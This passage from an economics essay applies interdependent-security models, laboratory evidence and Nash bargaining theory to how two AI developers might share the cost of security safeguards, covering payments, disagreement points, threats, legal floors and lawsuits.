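Regulation is closer to the computer case, because one developer's incident can lead to rules for all of them. It helps that there are few frontier developers, but even the Frontier Model Forum's six members would be enough to cut the value of protection from 200 to 118.

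If enough members of the group protect themselves, however, the others may follow, an effect called tipping. Suppose that six developers are in the computer case and that protection costs 150. It is worth 200 to a developer if all the others are protected, 162 if two of them are not, and 146 if three are not. So if any three of the six commit to protection, the other three will gain by buying it too. If protection costs 190 instead, even one unprotected developer lowers its value to 180 for everyone else, and they would all do better to drop it.

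Sometimes one company's investment in security is enough to make the others invest too. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, give an example with three airlines, one of which is five times as likely as either of the others to pass on a bomb. Screening bags costs each of the two safer airlines 85. It is worth at most 75 to each of them while the risky airline doesn't screen, so they don't either. Once the risky airline screens, screening is worth at least 90 to each of the others, and both start. If their costs differed, one might start first, which might then lead the other to start. Heal and Kunreuther call this cascading.

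They also show that if each company spreads its risk evenly over the others, the smallest group that can tip the rest consists of the companies that impose the largest expected losses on others. In a follow-up, Heal and Kunreuther find that this group is also the cheapest to bring in. For AI developers, this would mean starting with the company whose failure would do its rivals the most damage, which need not be the largest company or the one most interested in signing.

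Kearns and Ortiz, in *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, looked for tipping in a simulation based on 35,362 real flight reservations covering 122 airlines. They used passengers who changed airlines as a stand-in for transferred bags. Most of the smaller airlines quickly moved to full investment in screening, while the 13 busiest stopped investing because so many of their bags came from other airlines. When Kearns and Ortiz fixed the three busiest at full investment, others tipped towards investing too. The risks and costs in the simulation were assumed. Every airline had the same 1% chance of loading a bomb, and screening cost 0.9% of the loss from an explosion, just below the point where it stops being worthwhile even for an isolated airline. Tipping is easiest to produce near that point, so the simulation shows that it can happen in a realistic network, but not how often it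 would.

Tipping fails if some members wouldn't protect themselves whatever the others did, so the contract has to include a payment or a penalty for those members. Impatience is a common reason, since a company that may run out of money next year puts little value on avoiding a breach three years from now. Zhuang, Bier and Gupta show in *Subsidies in interdependent security with heterogeneous discount rates* that a few short-sighted members can make security a bad investment for far-sighted ones too.

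When attackers turn to less protected companies, each company that buys protection gives the others a stronger reason to buy it too, which can make tipping easier. Heal and Kunreuther expect more companies to invest in this case, though some of the spending only moves attacks to other companies.

### Laboratory tests

In experiments, people coordinate less reliably than in these models. Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, tested a game that has a good equilibrium and a bad one, like the game above with a protection cost of 190. When players had to decide simultaneously, they very often failed to reach the good equilibrium. They did better when they could choose when to move, and when each player's own investment could prevent the largest single threat to that player. The finding about timing supports staggering the commitments in a contract,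 so that the second developer can inspect the safeguards the first has installed before it has to spend anything.

Players did even worse in Shafran's (2010) *Interdependent security experiments*. He had 95 students play in groups of five or seven. In the basic version, with seven players, each could pay 4 cents a round to reduce the risk of losing 24 cents. Paying was the better choice on average only if at least five of the other six players paid. The groups reached an equilibrium, good or bad, in about 3% of the first 15 rounds. Students who had gone without protection and suffered a loss were about nine percentage points more likely to pay in the next round, but they were no more likely to pay after a round in which paying would have been the better choice. They seem to have reacted more to bad luck than to what the other players did.

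The low success rate exaggerates the problem, though. Even when everyone else paid, paying was worth less than a cent a round, and Shafran didn't show the students the average payoffs. AI developers would have much more at stake and could hire people to do the calculation. The habit of reacting to recent losses may be harder to get rid of. It would lead companies to buy safeguards after a breach and let them lapse in quiet years. A contract that fixes the spending plan for several years would guard against this.

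Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner’s dilemma games*, studied the harder problem, where each player does better by not investing, whatever the other does. They had 520 people, mostly students, play ten-round games in pairs. Protection cost 12 units a round. In one version, both players were certain to lose 10 units if only one invested and 16 if neither did. In the others, the losses were random but about the same on average.

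Players invested 57% of the time when losses were certain. When losses were random, they invested 31% of the time if they could see what their partner had done and 35% if they often couldn't. Players invested 26% of the time when an unprotected player had a 20% chance of causing a loss, and 41% when the chance was 60%, although the average loss was about the same. Players who skipped protection and suffered no loss were less likely to return a partner's cooperation in the next round.

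AI developers' situation is closer to the low-probability version, since serious breaches are rare. Informal cooperation between them would probably be weak, unless the possible losses are so large that fear of ruin changes how they behave. The experiment's stakes were too small to test that exception. Letting players see each other's choices didn't increase investment either, so inspection rights alone may do little to stop a developer in B's position from cutting back to save money. The contract would also have to attach a consequence to what the inspectors find.

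*Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings* (Gong, Heal and colleagues, 2011) is the most direct test of tipping. In the experiment, 288 people played 20 rounds in groups of six. Protection cost 32 units against a possible loss of 100, and was worth buying only if at least four of the other five players bought it. In some groups, two of the six players received a subsidy that cut their cost to 10, which made protection worthwhile for them whatever the others did.

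When losses were random, 6 of the 12 subsidised groups had at least five members investing by the last five rounds, compared with 2 of the 10 groups without a subsidy. With so few groups, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in six even if the subsidy had no effect. But individual choices also suggest that the subsidy increased investment. When two others in their group had a subsidy, players without one expected more members to invest and were somewhat more likely to invest themselves. More risk-averse players also invested more often, so a developer that fears bankruptcy may spend more alone than the risk-neutral calculation predicts.

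Gong and colleagues then had the same groups play another 20 rounds without the subsidy. When losses were random, players still invested 79% of the time. When losses were certain, investment fell from 74% to 68%, and many players said that the lower price had been their only reason to invest. Security losses are random, so developers that need only assurance could perhaps subsidise the first companies to commit, and stop after a year or two. This wouldn't work for A and B, because B would return to spending 8 as soon as A stopped paying.

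## Dividing the gain by Nash bargaining

At the joint optimum, any payment from A to B between 14 and 34 leaves both developers better off than without a contract. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) worked out how much each of two bargainers should expect to gain if they are equally skilled, highly rational and fully informed about each other's preferences. Assuming equal skill let him set aside differences in bargaining ability, which economists had thought the outcome depended on but had no way to model.

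Nash's problem consists of a disagreement point and a set of possible agreements. For A and B, the disagreement point is the non-cooperative outcome, where their expected costs are 246 and 92. An agreement that leaves them with expected costs of *C*ᴬ and *C*ᴮ gives them gains of 246 − *C*ᴬ and 92 − *C*ᴮ. Nash assumed that if two agreements are possible, so is any mixture of them, since the parties could toss a coin to choose between them.

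He then listed properties that a reasonable rule for choosing an agreement should have. In modern terms there are four.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it means for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | No other possible agreement is better for both | They don't leave part of the 20 unclaimed |
| Symmetry | If the two parties could swap places without changing the set of possible gains, they gain equally | Being larger doesn't by itself earn A a larger share |
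| Scale invariance | Measuring one party's gain in different units doesn't change the agreement | B can keep its accounts in euros |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change their choice | A ban on payments above 30 has no effect on a deal with a payment of 24 |

Only one rule satisfies all four. The parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, which for A and B is

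(246 − *C*ᴬ) × (92 − *C*ᴮ)

with neither gain allowed to be negative.

The proof begins by measuring each party's gain in units that make the agreement with the largest product (1, 1), which scale invariance permits. No possible agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1, the maximum. The possible agreements therefore all fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the best gains add up to exactly 2. In that set, efficiency and symmetry require the parties to choose (1, 1). Going back to the original set only removes agreements that the parties had not chosen, so by independence they still choose (1, 1).

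Nash assumed that neither party can affect the other without its consent, but B can hurt A at any time by cutting its own security budget. B might therefore threaten to do so to get better terms. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) later covers such threats. For now, suppose that if the talks fail, each developer spends what is best for itself.

### When A can pay B

A payment of *t* from A to B lowers A's gain by *t* and raises B's by the same amount, so they can divide the total gain, *G*, from any spending plan however they like. The product of their gains is largest when they divide *G* equally, and it then equals *G*²/4. Because this rises with *G*, they choose the plan with the largest total gain, which is the joint optimum.

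Before any payment, the joint optimum costs A 212 and B 106. For each to gain 10, A must pay B 24, making their final costs 236 and 82. B's safeguards cost 50, so A in effect pays for just under half of them. B's own contribution rises from 8 to 26, but its expected losses fall by 28.

A might object that this is too generous to B, because A's cost falls by only 4% while B's falls by 11%. Under Nash's axioms, this difference doesn't affect the split. Neither developer, large or small, can get any of the 20 without the other.

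The contract produces the same level of security however A and B divide the gain of 20. A payment of 15 gives nearly all the gain to A and a payment of 33 gives nearly all of it to B, but in both cases the chance of a breach is 8% at A and 10% at B. Anthropelos and Boonen (2019), in *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining*, describe the same pattern in contracts between an insurer and a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). Under the risk preferences they assume, bargaining power changes the premium but not how much of the risk the reinsurer takes on. A and B could therefore let their security teams settle the spending plan while their negotiators settle the payment.

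This separation requires a dollar to be worth the same to both developers, however many dollars change hands. It could fail if B were so short of cash that it couldn't pay its 26 without cutting something essential. The contract also has to fix the spending plan before either developer spends anything. The provider in Tsoy's model may train too little because it bargains over fees only after it has paid for training.

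B would have the same problem if it had to install its safeguards first and negotiate later. Suppose B expected A to pay it half of A's savings. Each percentage point of risk that B removed would then be worth 7 to B (4 from its own savings and 3 from A), so it would stop at *b* = 0.07 instead of 0.10. A may pay even less than half, because it would have little reason to pay for safeguards already protecting it.

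### When A can't pay B

A's board might refuse to send money to a competitor, or the lawyers might worry about how a competition authority would see it. A and B can then bargain only over how much each spends on its own safeguards. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts by which A and B reduce their chances of a breach beyond what they would do alone. A gains 600*y* from B's extra effort and loses 5,000*x*² on its own, while B gains 200*x* and loses 5,000*y*². So they maximise

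(600*y* − 5,000*x*²) × (200*x* − 5,000*y*²)

The solution is *x* ≈ 0.042 and *y* ≈ 0.029, which gives *a* ≈ 0.142 and *b* ≈ 0.069.

| | No contract | Bargain without a payment | Bargain with a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach at A | 10% | 5.8% | 8% |
| Chance of a breach at B | 16% | 13.1% | 10% |
| Cost of A's safeguards | 50 | 100 | 72 |
| Cost of B's safeguards | 8 | 24 | 50 |
| Payment from A to B | 0 | 0 | 24 |
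| A's expected cost | 246 | 237 | 236 |
| B's expected cost | 92 | 88 | 82 |
| Combined expected cost | 338 | 325 | 318 |

A gains 8.65 and B gains 4.16, so together they capture about 12.8 of the possible 20. They miss the rest because A spends too much on safeguards and B spends too little. A's last percentage point costs about 14 and saves the pair only 12, while B stops when another point would cost about 7 and save 10. Their total spending is 124, slightly more than the 122 they would spend at the joint optimum.

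A spends too much because, without cash payments, extra safety at A is the only thing it can offer B. Raising *a* from 0.12 to 0.142 costs A 6.7, net of the reduction in its own losses, and benefits B by 4.3. If A could pay B in cash, it could provide the same benefit for 4.3.

Nash's own example has the same feature. Bill and Jack can swap possessions but have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so their combined gain would be larger if Bill kept it. Bill gives it up because he has no less wasteful way to compensate Jack for the pen. If the values were in dollars and both had cash, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack enough for each to gain $9.

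The best argument for joint funding is that no plan can capture the full gain of 20 without a payment. Otherwise, the most A and B could gain together from a plan acceptable to B is 16.4, all of which would go to A.

A bargain without payments also needs each developer to have something the other wants. If a breach at A cost B nothing, A's safeguards would be worthless to B, so B would have no reason to agree to a deal. If A could pay B, the pair could still gain 18 from better security at B. The problem doesn't arise when everyone benefits from the same investment. *Content and Access Networks Synergies* (2025) models online content providers that can pay jointly for an investment they all use. When they bargain, they invest a positive amount exactly when a central planner would.

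Instead of cash, A could lend B engineers, buy security services for it or give it computing power, as Delangue asked OpenAI to do for the Hugging Face community. This help is worth nearly as much to B as cash if B would have bought the same things anyway, and it is easier to explain to a board that doesn't want to subsidise a rival.

### The disputed axiom

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the axiom economists have disputed most. Nash defended it by arguing that if two parties would agree on a bargain with every option open, they should also be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the other options. Ruling those options out would then leave the bargain unchanged.

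Suppose a competition authority worries that A's payment could hide a subsidy, and rules that B may not gain more than 10 from the contract. Equal gains of 10 are still possible, so under Nash's rule A still pays 24. But A's negotiator could ask why the payment should stay the same when the most B can gain has fallen from 20 to 10 and the most A can gain hasn't changed.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes a rule that supports A's position. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. Before the ruling, that maximum is 20 for both, and the rule gives the same result as Nash's. After the ruling, it is 20 for A and 10 for B, so A gains 13.3, B gains 6.7, and the payment falls from 24 to 20.7.

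Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule replaces independence with monotonicity. Roughly, if new options let B gain at least as much as before for every gain A might have, B shouldn't end up worse off. Nash's rule can break this condition. For example, suppose two other developers can't pay each other, but can choose among plans with gains of (0, 20), (15, 15) and (20, 0), or toss a coin between them. Nash's rule picks (15, 15). If a new security tool then makes (20, 14) possible, the product of the gains rises from 225 to 280, so Nash's rule picks (20, 14). The second developer's gain falls by 1, even though the tool only added options. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would give each developer about 15.4.

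Another rule, the egalitarian solution, gives both parties the largest equal gain available. *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) applies it, among others, to bargaining between the maker of a general-purpose AI model and the specialist firms that adapt it. With several specialists, the rule can equalise the maker's gain only with that of the highest-cost specialist. Unlike the other two rules, the egalitarian solution requires the parties to agree on a common unit for comparing their gains, but this is easy enough for two companies that measure their gains in dollars.

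For A and B, the choice between these rules matters less than whether A can pay. If it can, and nobody limits the payment, all three rules give each developer 10. If it can't, Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's still give the same result, because with these cost curves the problem is symmetric once each developer's gain is measured in suitable units. The egalitarian rule gives each about 5.6, for a total of 11.2, compared with 12.8 under the other two. The choice of rule therefore matters mainly when someone has capped the payment.

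### An application to retailers and banks

Nagurney and Shukla (2017), in *Multifirm Models of Cybersecurity Investment Competition vs. Cooperation and Network Vulnerability*, computed Nash bargaining solutions for real companies. In their model, each firm *i* chooses a security level *s*ᵢ between 0 (no protection) and just under 1. The chance of a successful attack on it is

*p*ᵢ = (1 − *s*ᵢ)(1 − *s̄*)

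where *s̄* is the average security level of all the firms. The second factor is the chance that someone attacks the network, and the first is the chance that the attack gets through at firm *i*. So one firm's spending lowers the others' risk of a breach, which it doesn't do in the case of A and B. The cost of security rises without limit as *s*ᵢ approaches 1.

The disagreement point is the Nash equilibrium, and the firms bargain over security levels without paying each other. Nagurney and Shukla compare the bargained levels with those that maximise the firms' total utility. Their first case is Target and Home Depot, US retailers that had each suffered a theft of data on tens of millions of customers. The table gives their published results, with chances of attack calculated from the formula.

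| | Equilibrium | Bargained | Highest total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's security level | 0.384 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Home Depot's security level | 0.317 | 0.409 | 0.388 |
| Chance of a successful attack on Target | 40% | 32% | 31% |
| Chance of a successful attack on Home Depot | 44% | 34% | 35% |
| Target's gain in utility | – | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Home Depot's gain in utility | – | 0.001 | 0.004 |

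Bargaining makes both companies noticeably safer but hardly changes their utility, which starts at 269.265 for Target and 280.530 for Home Depot. Utility in the model is the square root of wealth in millions of dollars, so the gains are worth roughly $3 million to Target and $0.6 million to Home Depot, not the $6,000 and $1,000 that Nagurney and Shukla infer. Even these larger gains are less than 0.005% of each company's annual revenue and might not cover the cost of negotiating.

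The published bargained levels also don't maximise the product of the gains. The levels with the highest total utility give a product about twice as large, a difference too big to come from rounding. Recalculating with the same formulas and inputs gives bargained levels of about 0.46 and 0.39, with nearly equal gains. The software probably stopped searching too early because the product is so close to zero. The corrected levels are almost the same as those with the highest total utility, as expected for two companies of similar size with similar losses.

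The problem seems to disappear when attack damage and security costs are larger. In one variation, Nagurney and Shukla raised the damage from an attack from about $150 million to about $25 billion and made security several hundred times more expensive. Bargaining then raised Target's security level from 0.169 to 0.262 and Home Depot's from 0.066 to 0.164, and each firm's utility rose by about 1.1.

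Their second case, with three banks, is closer to A and B because the firms differ more. With damage and security costs scaled up in a similar way, maximising total utility would leave Citibank worse off than at the equilibrium (132.3 against 133.2), while HSBC would gain 9.9. Citibank would refuse, just as B refuses the joint optimum without a payment. Bargaining over security levels alone makes all three banks better off and captures about 86% of the total available gain. HSBC could easily have compensated Citibank for accepting the plan that maximises total utility, but the model doesn't include payments.

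In slides with the same title, Nagurney and Shukla (2019) add a case with Shell, BP and Exxon Mobil. The assumed damage is so large compared with the cost of security that all three companies choose security levels above 0.93 on their own, and bargaining adds only about one percentage point.

The inputs to all these cases are illustrative. Nagurney and Shukla use annual revenue for the retailers' wealth and scale the cost of security by the number of employees, so the variation with expensive security amounts to assuming that Target has 100 million employees. Headcount would be a particularly bad guide to what a frontier developer needs to spend, because it can have a few thousand employees and weights worth billions. The model shows how to set up the calculation, and that similar companies can manage without payments better than dissimilar ones, but it can't be used to estimate how much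 AI developers would gain.

### Unequal bargaining weights

Nash's symmetry axiom assumes that neither side is the stronger bargainer. Without it, the rule becomes to maximise

(A's gain)ʷ × (B's gain)¹⁻ʷ

where *w* is A's bargaining weight, between 0 and 1. If payments are possible, A simply gets a share *w* of the gain. A weight of 0.75 gives A 15 and B 5, so the payment is 19.

Without payments, the bargaining weights also affect security. At *w* = 0.75, A spends slightly less, at *a* = 0.137, and B has to spend more, at *b* = 0.072. The total gain rises from 12.8 to 14.7 because A uses its bargaining power to demand more safeguards from B, where they were most lacking. Giving B the greater weight would have the opposite effect.

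Analysts often assume a bargaining weight without explaining it. *Co-Investment with Payoff-Sharing Mechanism for Cooperative Decision-Making in Network Design Games* (2025), for example, allows operators that invest in a network together to have different bargaining power, and uses the non-cooperative equilibrium as the disagreement point. This is convenient, but analysts who don't have to explain the weight can justify any division of the gain.

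One explanation is patience. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain, and each refusal delays the agreement by one round. Suppose both value a gain in the next round at a fraction *δ* of the same gain now. The proposer must offer the other party just enough to stop it from waiting, which is *δ* times what that party would get by making the next offer. So the proposer's share, *s*, satisfies *s* = 1 − *δs*, which gives *s* = 1/(1 + *δ*). If each round of delay reduces the gain's value by 10%, the first proposer gets 53% of it. As the rounds get shorter, *δ* approaches 1 and the proposer's share approaches half.

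Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain that as bargaining rounds become very short, A's share of the gain approaches B's discount rate divided by the sum of both rates, so the less patient party gets less. Suppose A has plenty of cash and discounts the future at 10% a year, while B needs the contract to reassure its investors and discounts at 30%. A then gets 0.3/0.4, or 75% of the gain, which matches the weight of 0.75 used earlier.

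The parties may instead hurry because something could end the talks, such as a takeover of B or a new law. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that this risk also leads to Nash's solution when it is small in each round. Both parties lose the deal if talks break down, so the risk doesn't favour the patient one. When the parties are impatient and also face this risk, each party's weight is proportional to 1/(*λ* + *ρ*), where *λ* is the yearly rate at which talks break down and *ρ* is the party's discount rate. If talks like these break down about once every two years (*λ* = 0.5), A's share falls from 75% to 57%, and it pays 22.6 instead of 19.

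Rasmusen derives an equal division differently. In his model, being tough raises the risk of breakdown. Whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough. He also allows for differences in bargaining strength, which make the division unequal.

The alternating-offers result depends on the kind of cost that delay imposes. If each round costs each party a fixed sum, such as legal fees, the party with the lower fees takes the whole gain when it makes the first offer. If the party with the higher fees makes the first offer, it keeps only an amount equal to the other party's fee for one round. A small difference in legal fees could then decide who gets nearly all of the 20, which is implausible in a real negotiation. It is therefore hard to justify treating any exact share from these models as a forecast.

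Binmore and colleagues favour Nash's rule over Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Ordinary haggling leads to Nash's solution under fairly natural assumptions. The procedure they describe for reaching Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution starts with an auction for the right to make the first proposal and may end with a referee holding a lottery. They doubt that this counts as bargaining in the usual sense.

For A and B, an equal division is a sensible place to start, and a developer that wants more should have to show why delay or breakdown would hurt the other side more. Being larger does not show this, since a large developer with a product launch waiting on the contract may be the more impatient one. This guidance is weaker with three developers, because taking turns to propose can lead to any division if each developer values a gain in the next round at half or more of its value now.

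## Choosing and contesting the disagreement point

The payment of 24 depends on what A and B would do if their talks failed. So far each would simply spend what is best for itself, but either could argue for a different starting point. If they can make payments of any size and they divide the gain equally, A's final cost is

*C*ᴬ = (318 + *D*ᴬ − *D*ᴮ) / 2

Here 318 is the pair's combined cost at the joint optimum, and *D*ᴬ and *D*ᴮ are their expected costs without a contract. B bears the rest of the 318. Only the gap between *D*ᴬ and *D*ᴮ affects the division, so if A can show that failed talks would cost B another 10, A's final cost falls by 5.

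### What would happen without a contract

| If the talks fail | A's cost | B's cost | Gain from a contract | Payment from A to B | A's final cost | B's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each spends what is best for itself | 246 | 92 | 20 | 24 | 236 | 82 |
| Neither buys any safeguards | 320 | 120 | 122 | 47 | 259 | 59 |
| B spends nothing and A does what is best for itself | 270 | 100 | 52 | 32 | 244 | 74 |
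| Both carry out their best threats | 272 | 104 | 58 | 31 | 243 | 75 |
| The law makes each cut its risk by at least 8 points | 222 | 100 | 4 | 8 | 220 | 98 |
| Each can sue the other, with a 50% chance of winning | 198.5 | 124.5 | 5 | −16 | 196 | 122 |

The spending plan is the joint optimum in every case. When both developers are fully informed and can pay each other freely, the disagreement point affects how much one pays the other but not the level of security. The difference is large, with B's final cost at 59 in one case and 122 in another.

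The disagreement point is usually the non-cooperative outcome, because that is what the developers would do if they failed to agree. *Co-Investment with Payoff-Sharing Mechanism for Cooperative Decision-Making in Network Design Games* uses it because operators whose talks fail would put their whole budgets into their own networks. This choice also ensures that nobody signs a deal that is worse than going alone.

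Starting from no safeguards at all makes sense for something that neither developer would buy alone, such as an audit of a shared supplier, but not for the whole security budget, because A would spend 50 for its own protection anyway. Similarly, when the internet companies in *Content and Access Networks Synergies* act alone, usually only one of them pays for the network they share, but all of them still invest in their own equipment. If A and B started from no safeguards, they would credit the contract with a gain of 122, even though they would have had 102 of that without it. A would then pay B almost twice as much.

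### Offers from elsewhere

B might have another option, such as a contract with a third developer, that would leave it 6 better off than spending alone. If this option were the disagreement point, B would get 6 plus half of the remaining 14, for a gain of 13 and a payment of 27.

In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues explain why this can be wrong. They extend Rubinstein's alternating-offers model by letting a party leave after refusing an offer. If both parties are equally patient and the rounds are short, an outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than half of the gain. B already gets 10 from A, so it would never leave for 6, and A knows this. If the outside contract were worth 14 to B, A would have to match it but not exceed it, so B would gain 14 and A would keep 6. Treating the option as the disagreement point would instead give B 17.

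*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* shows that the right method depends on why the parties want to settle. If they want to avoid delay, the disagreement point is what they get while the talks drag on. For A and B this is the non-cooperative outcome, and B's outside offer only sets a minimum on what it will accept. If they fear that something will end the talks for good, the disagreement point is what they would get afterwards, which includes B's outside offer. B should therefore argue that the talks could collapse at any moment, and A should argue that the only risk is delay.

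The outcome also depends on when a party can leave. In the survey's model, a party must hear an offer from the other side before leaving, which gives the other side a last chance to save the deal. If a party can instead leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, as in a deal made quickly over the telephone, it can call that offer final. The theory then allows both outcomes in which the other side believes this and outcomes in which it doesn't.

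*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two methods in a laboratory. The usual method treats an outside option as the disagreement point. The other predicts that the option is irrelevant unless someone would really take it, and this prediction did well compared with the usual method.

### Threats to stay insecure

B could also try to make the disagreement point worse for A on purpose. In Nash's 1953 model, each party first commits to a threat that it must carry out if they don't agree. B's best threat is to spend nothing on safeguards. This would raise B's disagreement cost by 8 and A's by 24, widening the gap between them by 16 and lowering B's final cost by 8.

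A's best response is to threaten a small cut of its own, from ten points of risk reduction to eight. Carrying out the cut would leave A worse off by 2 and B by 4, and the threat wins A back only 1 of the 8 it lost. A has the weaker position because its safeguards mostly protect A, while a breach at B hurts A more than it hurts B.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, give a formula that reaches the same result by splitting the problem into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the cooperative part, each developer bears 159, half of the lowest combined cost. In the competitive part, B tries only to make A's cost exceed its own by as much as possible, and A tries to keep the difference small. A's cost ends up 168 higher than B's (272 − 104). Half of that difference, 84, is added to A's share and subtracted from B's, so A bears 243 and B bears 75. Kalai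 and Kalai also show that several rival theories of threats give identical answers when two fully informed parties can pay each other. In that setting, there is therefore little to dispute about how much a threat is worth, provided the other side believes it.

A has good reason not to believe B's threat, because once the talks had failed, carrying it out would give B an expected cost of 100, compared with 92 for going back to its usual safeguards. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues likewise hold that the other side can dismiss any threat as bombast unless the party making it would gain by carrying it out. A real developer would have other reasons to back down. It would have to tell a competitor that it planned to run without safeguards, and if the message leaked, attackers and customers would learn of the plan. A court might later treat the message as evidence of negligence.

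B's threat is more believable if the two developers expect to bargain repeatedly. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extend Nash's reasoning to long relationships and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there. If B refused to sign for a year and bought no safeguards, its expected cost that year would be 100 instead of 82. If A then gave in, B would save 8 in every later year and recover the extra 18 during the third. But A might not give in, and B might suffer a breach first.

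B may also be too short of money to pay for safeguards on its own. In that case (270, 100) is what would happen if the talks failed, and A should accept it as the disagreement point. B's accounts would be better evidence of this than anything B said in the talks.

Cheaper threats are easier to believe. A could stop warning B about new attacks, for example, which would cost A almost nothing.

### Legal floors and lawsuits

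Suppose the law requires each developer to cut its chance of a breach by at least eight percentage points, to 12% or less. A already does more. B would have to double its cut from four points to eight, so it could no longer ask A to pay for the extra four. The payment falls from 24 to 8, which leaves A 16 better off and B 16 worse off. A therefore has reason to lobby for this minimum and B to lobby against it, even if both expect to sign a contract that requires much larger cuts.

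The floor also makes threats nearly worthless. B can't legally go below eight points, so the best threats would now leave A with a final cost of 219 and B with 99, each only 1 away from the result without threats.

But a floor leaves less to gain from a contract. If drafting the contract and auditing both developers cost 6, the developers would sign without a floor, because they would gain 20, but not with one, because they would gain only 4. The floor would then raise A's chance of a breach from 8% to 10% and B's from 10% to 12%. If they would not have signed even without the floor, it improves security by cutting B's chance of a breach from 16% to 12%. A regulator setting a modest floor therefore needs some idea of whether the developers would have reached an agreement without it. A floor set at the joint optimum avoids the problem, because the developers would have to reach that level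 of security with or without a contract.

Lawsuits can reverse the direction of the payment. Suppose each developer could sue for what the other's breach cost it, with a 50% chance of recovering everything, and ignore legal fees. A breach at B would cost B 700 on average instead of 400, because B would have a 50% chance of owing A 600. B would spend more on safeguards even without a contract, and A could ask for payment in return for giving up its right to sue. In the contract, B pays A 16 and both give up that right.

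A threat to sue is easier to believe than a threat to stay insecure, because suing can pay for itself. But if both sides know that a claim is too weak or too expensive to pursue, the right to sue should hardly affect the payment.

Sákovics and a co-author base a theory of bargaining on how the parties would resolve the conflict if they failed to agree. In their model, the disagreement point depends on which outcomes are possible, so it can move when the stakes change. This fits lawsuits well, because if the damage from a breach doubles, so does the amount A could claim. The developers would then need to recalculate the disagreement point before renewing their contract.

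### When the disagreement point affects security

If A can't pay B, the disagreement point changes the spending plan as well as the division of the gain. If B can commit to spending nothing when the talks fail, *a* rises from 0.142 to 0.145 and *b* falls from 0.069 to 0.067. A has to make itself even safer to get B's agreement, B does less in return, and their combined cost rises by about 1.4.

The legal floor has a larger and better effect. Starting from the floor, A and B agree on *a* = 0.125 and *b* = 0.088, which lowers their combined cost from 325 to 319, almost as low as the joint optimum. The law gives A most of the protection it would otherwise have to buy by overspending on its own safeguards. The case for a legal minimum is therefore stronger if competition law or company politics prevents developers from paying each other.

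A may also not know how well B could manage without a contract. It may then offer too little, and the talks may fail even though both could have gained. Kalai and Kalai's formula extends to such private information only when the facts come out later, as they do with forecasts of the weather or the market. A breach would reveal some facts about B's security, but the disagreement point depends on what B would have spent if it hadn't signed, and nobody would ever find that out.

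B could also cut its security before the talks begin. This can work where an open threat would fail, because B has already made the cut. Suppose B drops its safeguards for six months of talks and couldn't rebuild them within the year unless A lent it engineers under the contract. A then faces the disagreement point (270, 100), and B's final cost falls by 8. The lapse costs B only 4 on average over the six months. It costs A 12, on top of the larger payment, so the pair loses 16 to move 8 from A to B.

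Some experimental evidence suggests that the prospect of bargaining weakens effort beforehand. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, credited people with 15p for each word they encoded. In some rounds this money was their pay, and in others it was what they would get if they failed to agree with a partner on how to divide £10. In theory, a bargainer gains 50p from each extra pound of fallback, so an extra word should be worth only half as much in the bargaining rounds. People did work less hard before bargaining, but the effect was weak.

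A developer in B's position has a stronger reason to hold back than they did, because their effort improved only their own fallback, while B's safeguards also improve A's. When B has cut its risk by four points, another dollar spent on safeguards saves B a dollar and A $1.50.

Formal models often leave this problem out. For example, the co-investment model for network operators assumes that the share of its budget each operator reserves for joint projects is fixed, and leaves the strategic choice of that share to later work. A practical defence is to base the disagreement point on B's audited spending from before anyone proposed a contract. This won't help if B expected the talks, and it is unfair to B if its costs have really changed since then.

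### How far real bargainers respond

In experiments, people use a strong bargaining position less than the theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had pairs of people divide a sum of money. Both players knew what each would get if they failed to agree. These fallback payments varied at random between 5% and 45% of the sum, and players changed partners between rounds.

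In theory, an extra dollar in a player's fallback payoff should raise that player's share by 50 cents and lower the partner's by the same amount. The actual effects were about 20 cents when each player made a single demand without seeing the other's, and about 30 cents when players could exchange offers freely. A simple model in which players also care about each other's payoffs explains this weak response, but risk aversion does not.

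Players might have ignored the fallback payments because luck determined them. In the 2017 experiment, 176 people, mostly students, earned theirs through the coding task. Some got shorter words, which were quicker to code, so their fallbacks were usually higher. In about a quarter of the pairs, one player had earned more than £5 and would have lost money by accepting an equal split of the £10. The table shows how strongly the agreements responded to the fallbacks, as a share of the response theory predicts.

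| | Single demands | Two minutes of free offers |
|---|---|---|
| Both fallbacks below half of the money | 25% | 68% |
| One fallback above half | 72% | 87% |

Equal splits explain much of the pattern. When neither fallback was above £5, 54% of agreements after single demands and 42% of agreements after free offers split the money equally. When one fallback was above £5, 5% and 8% did.

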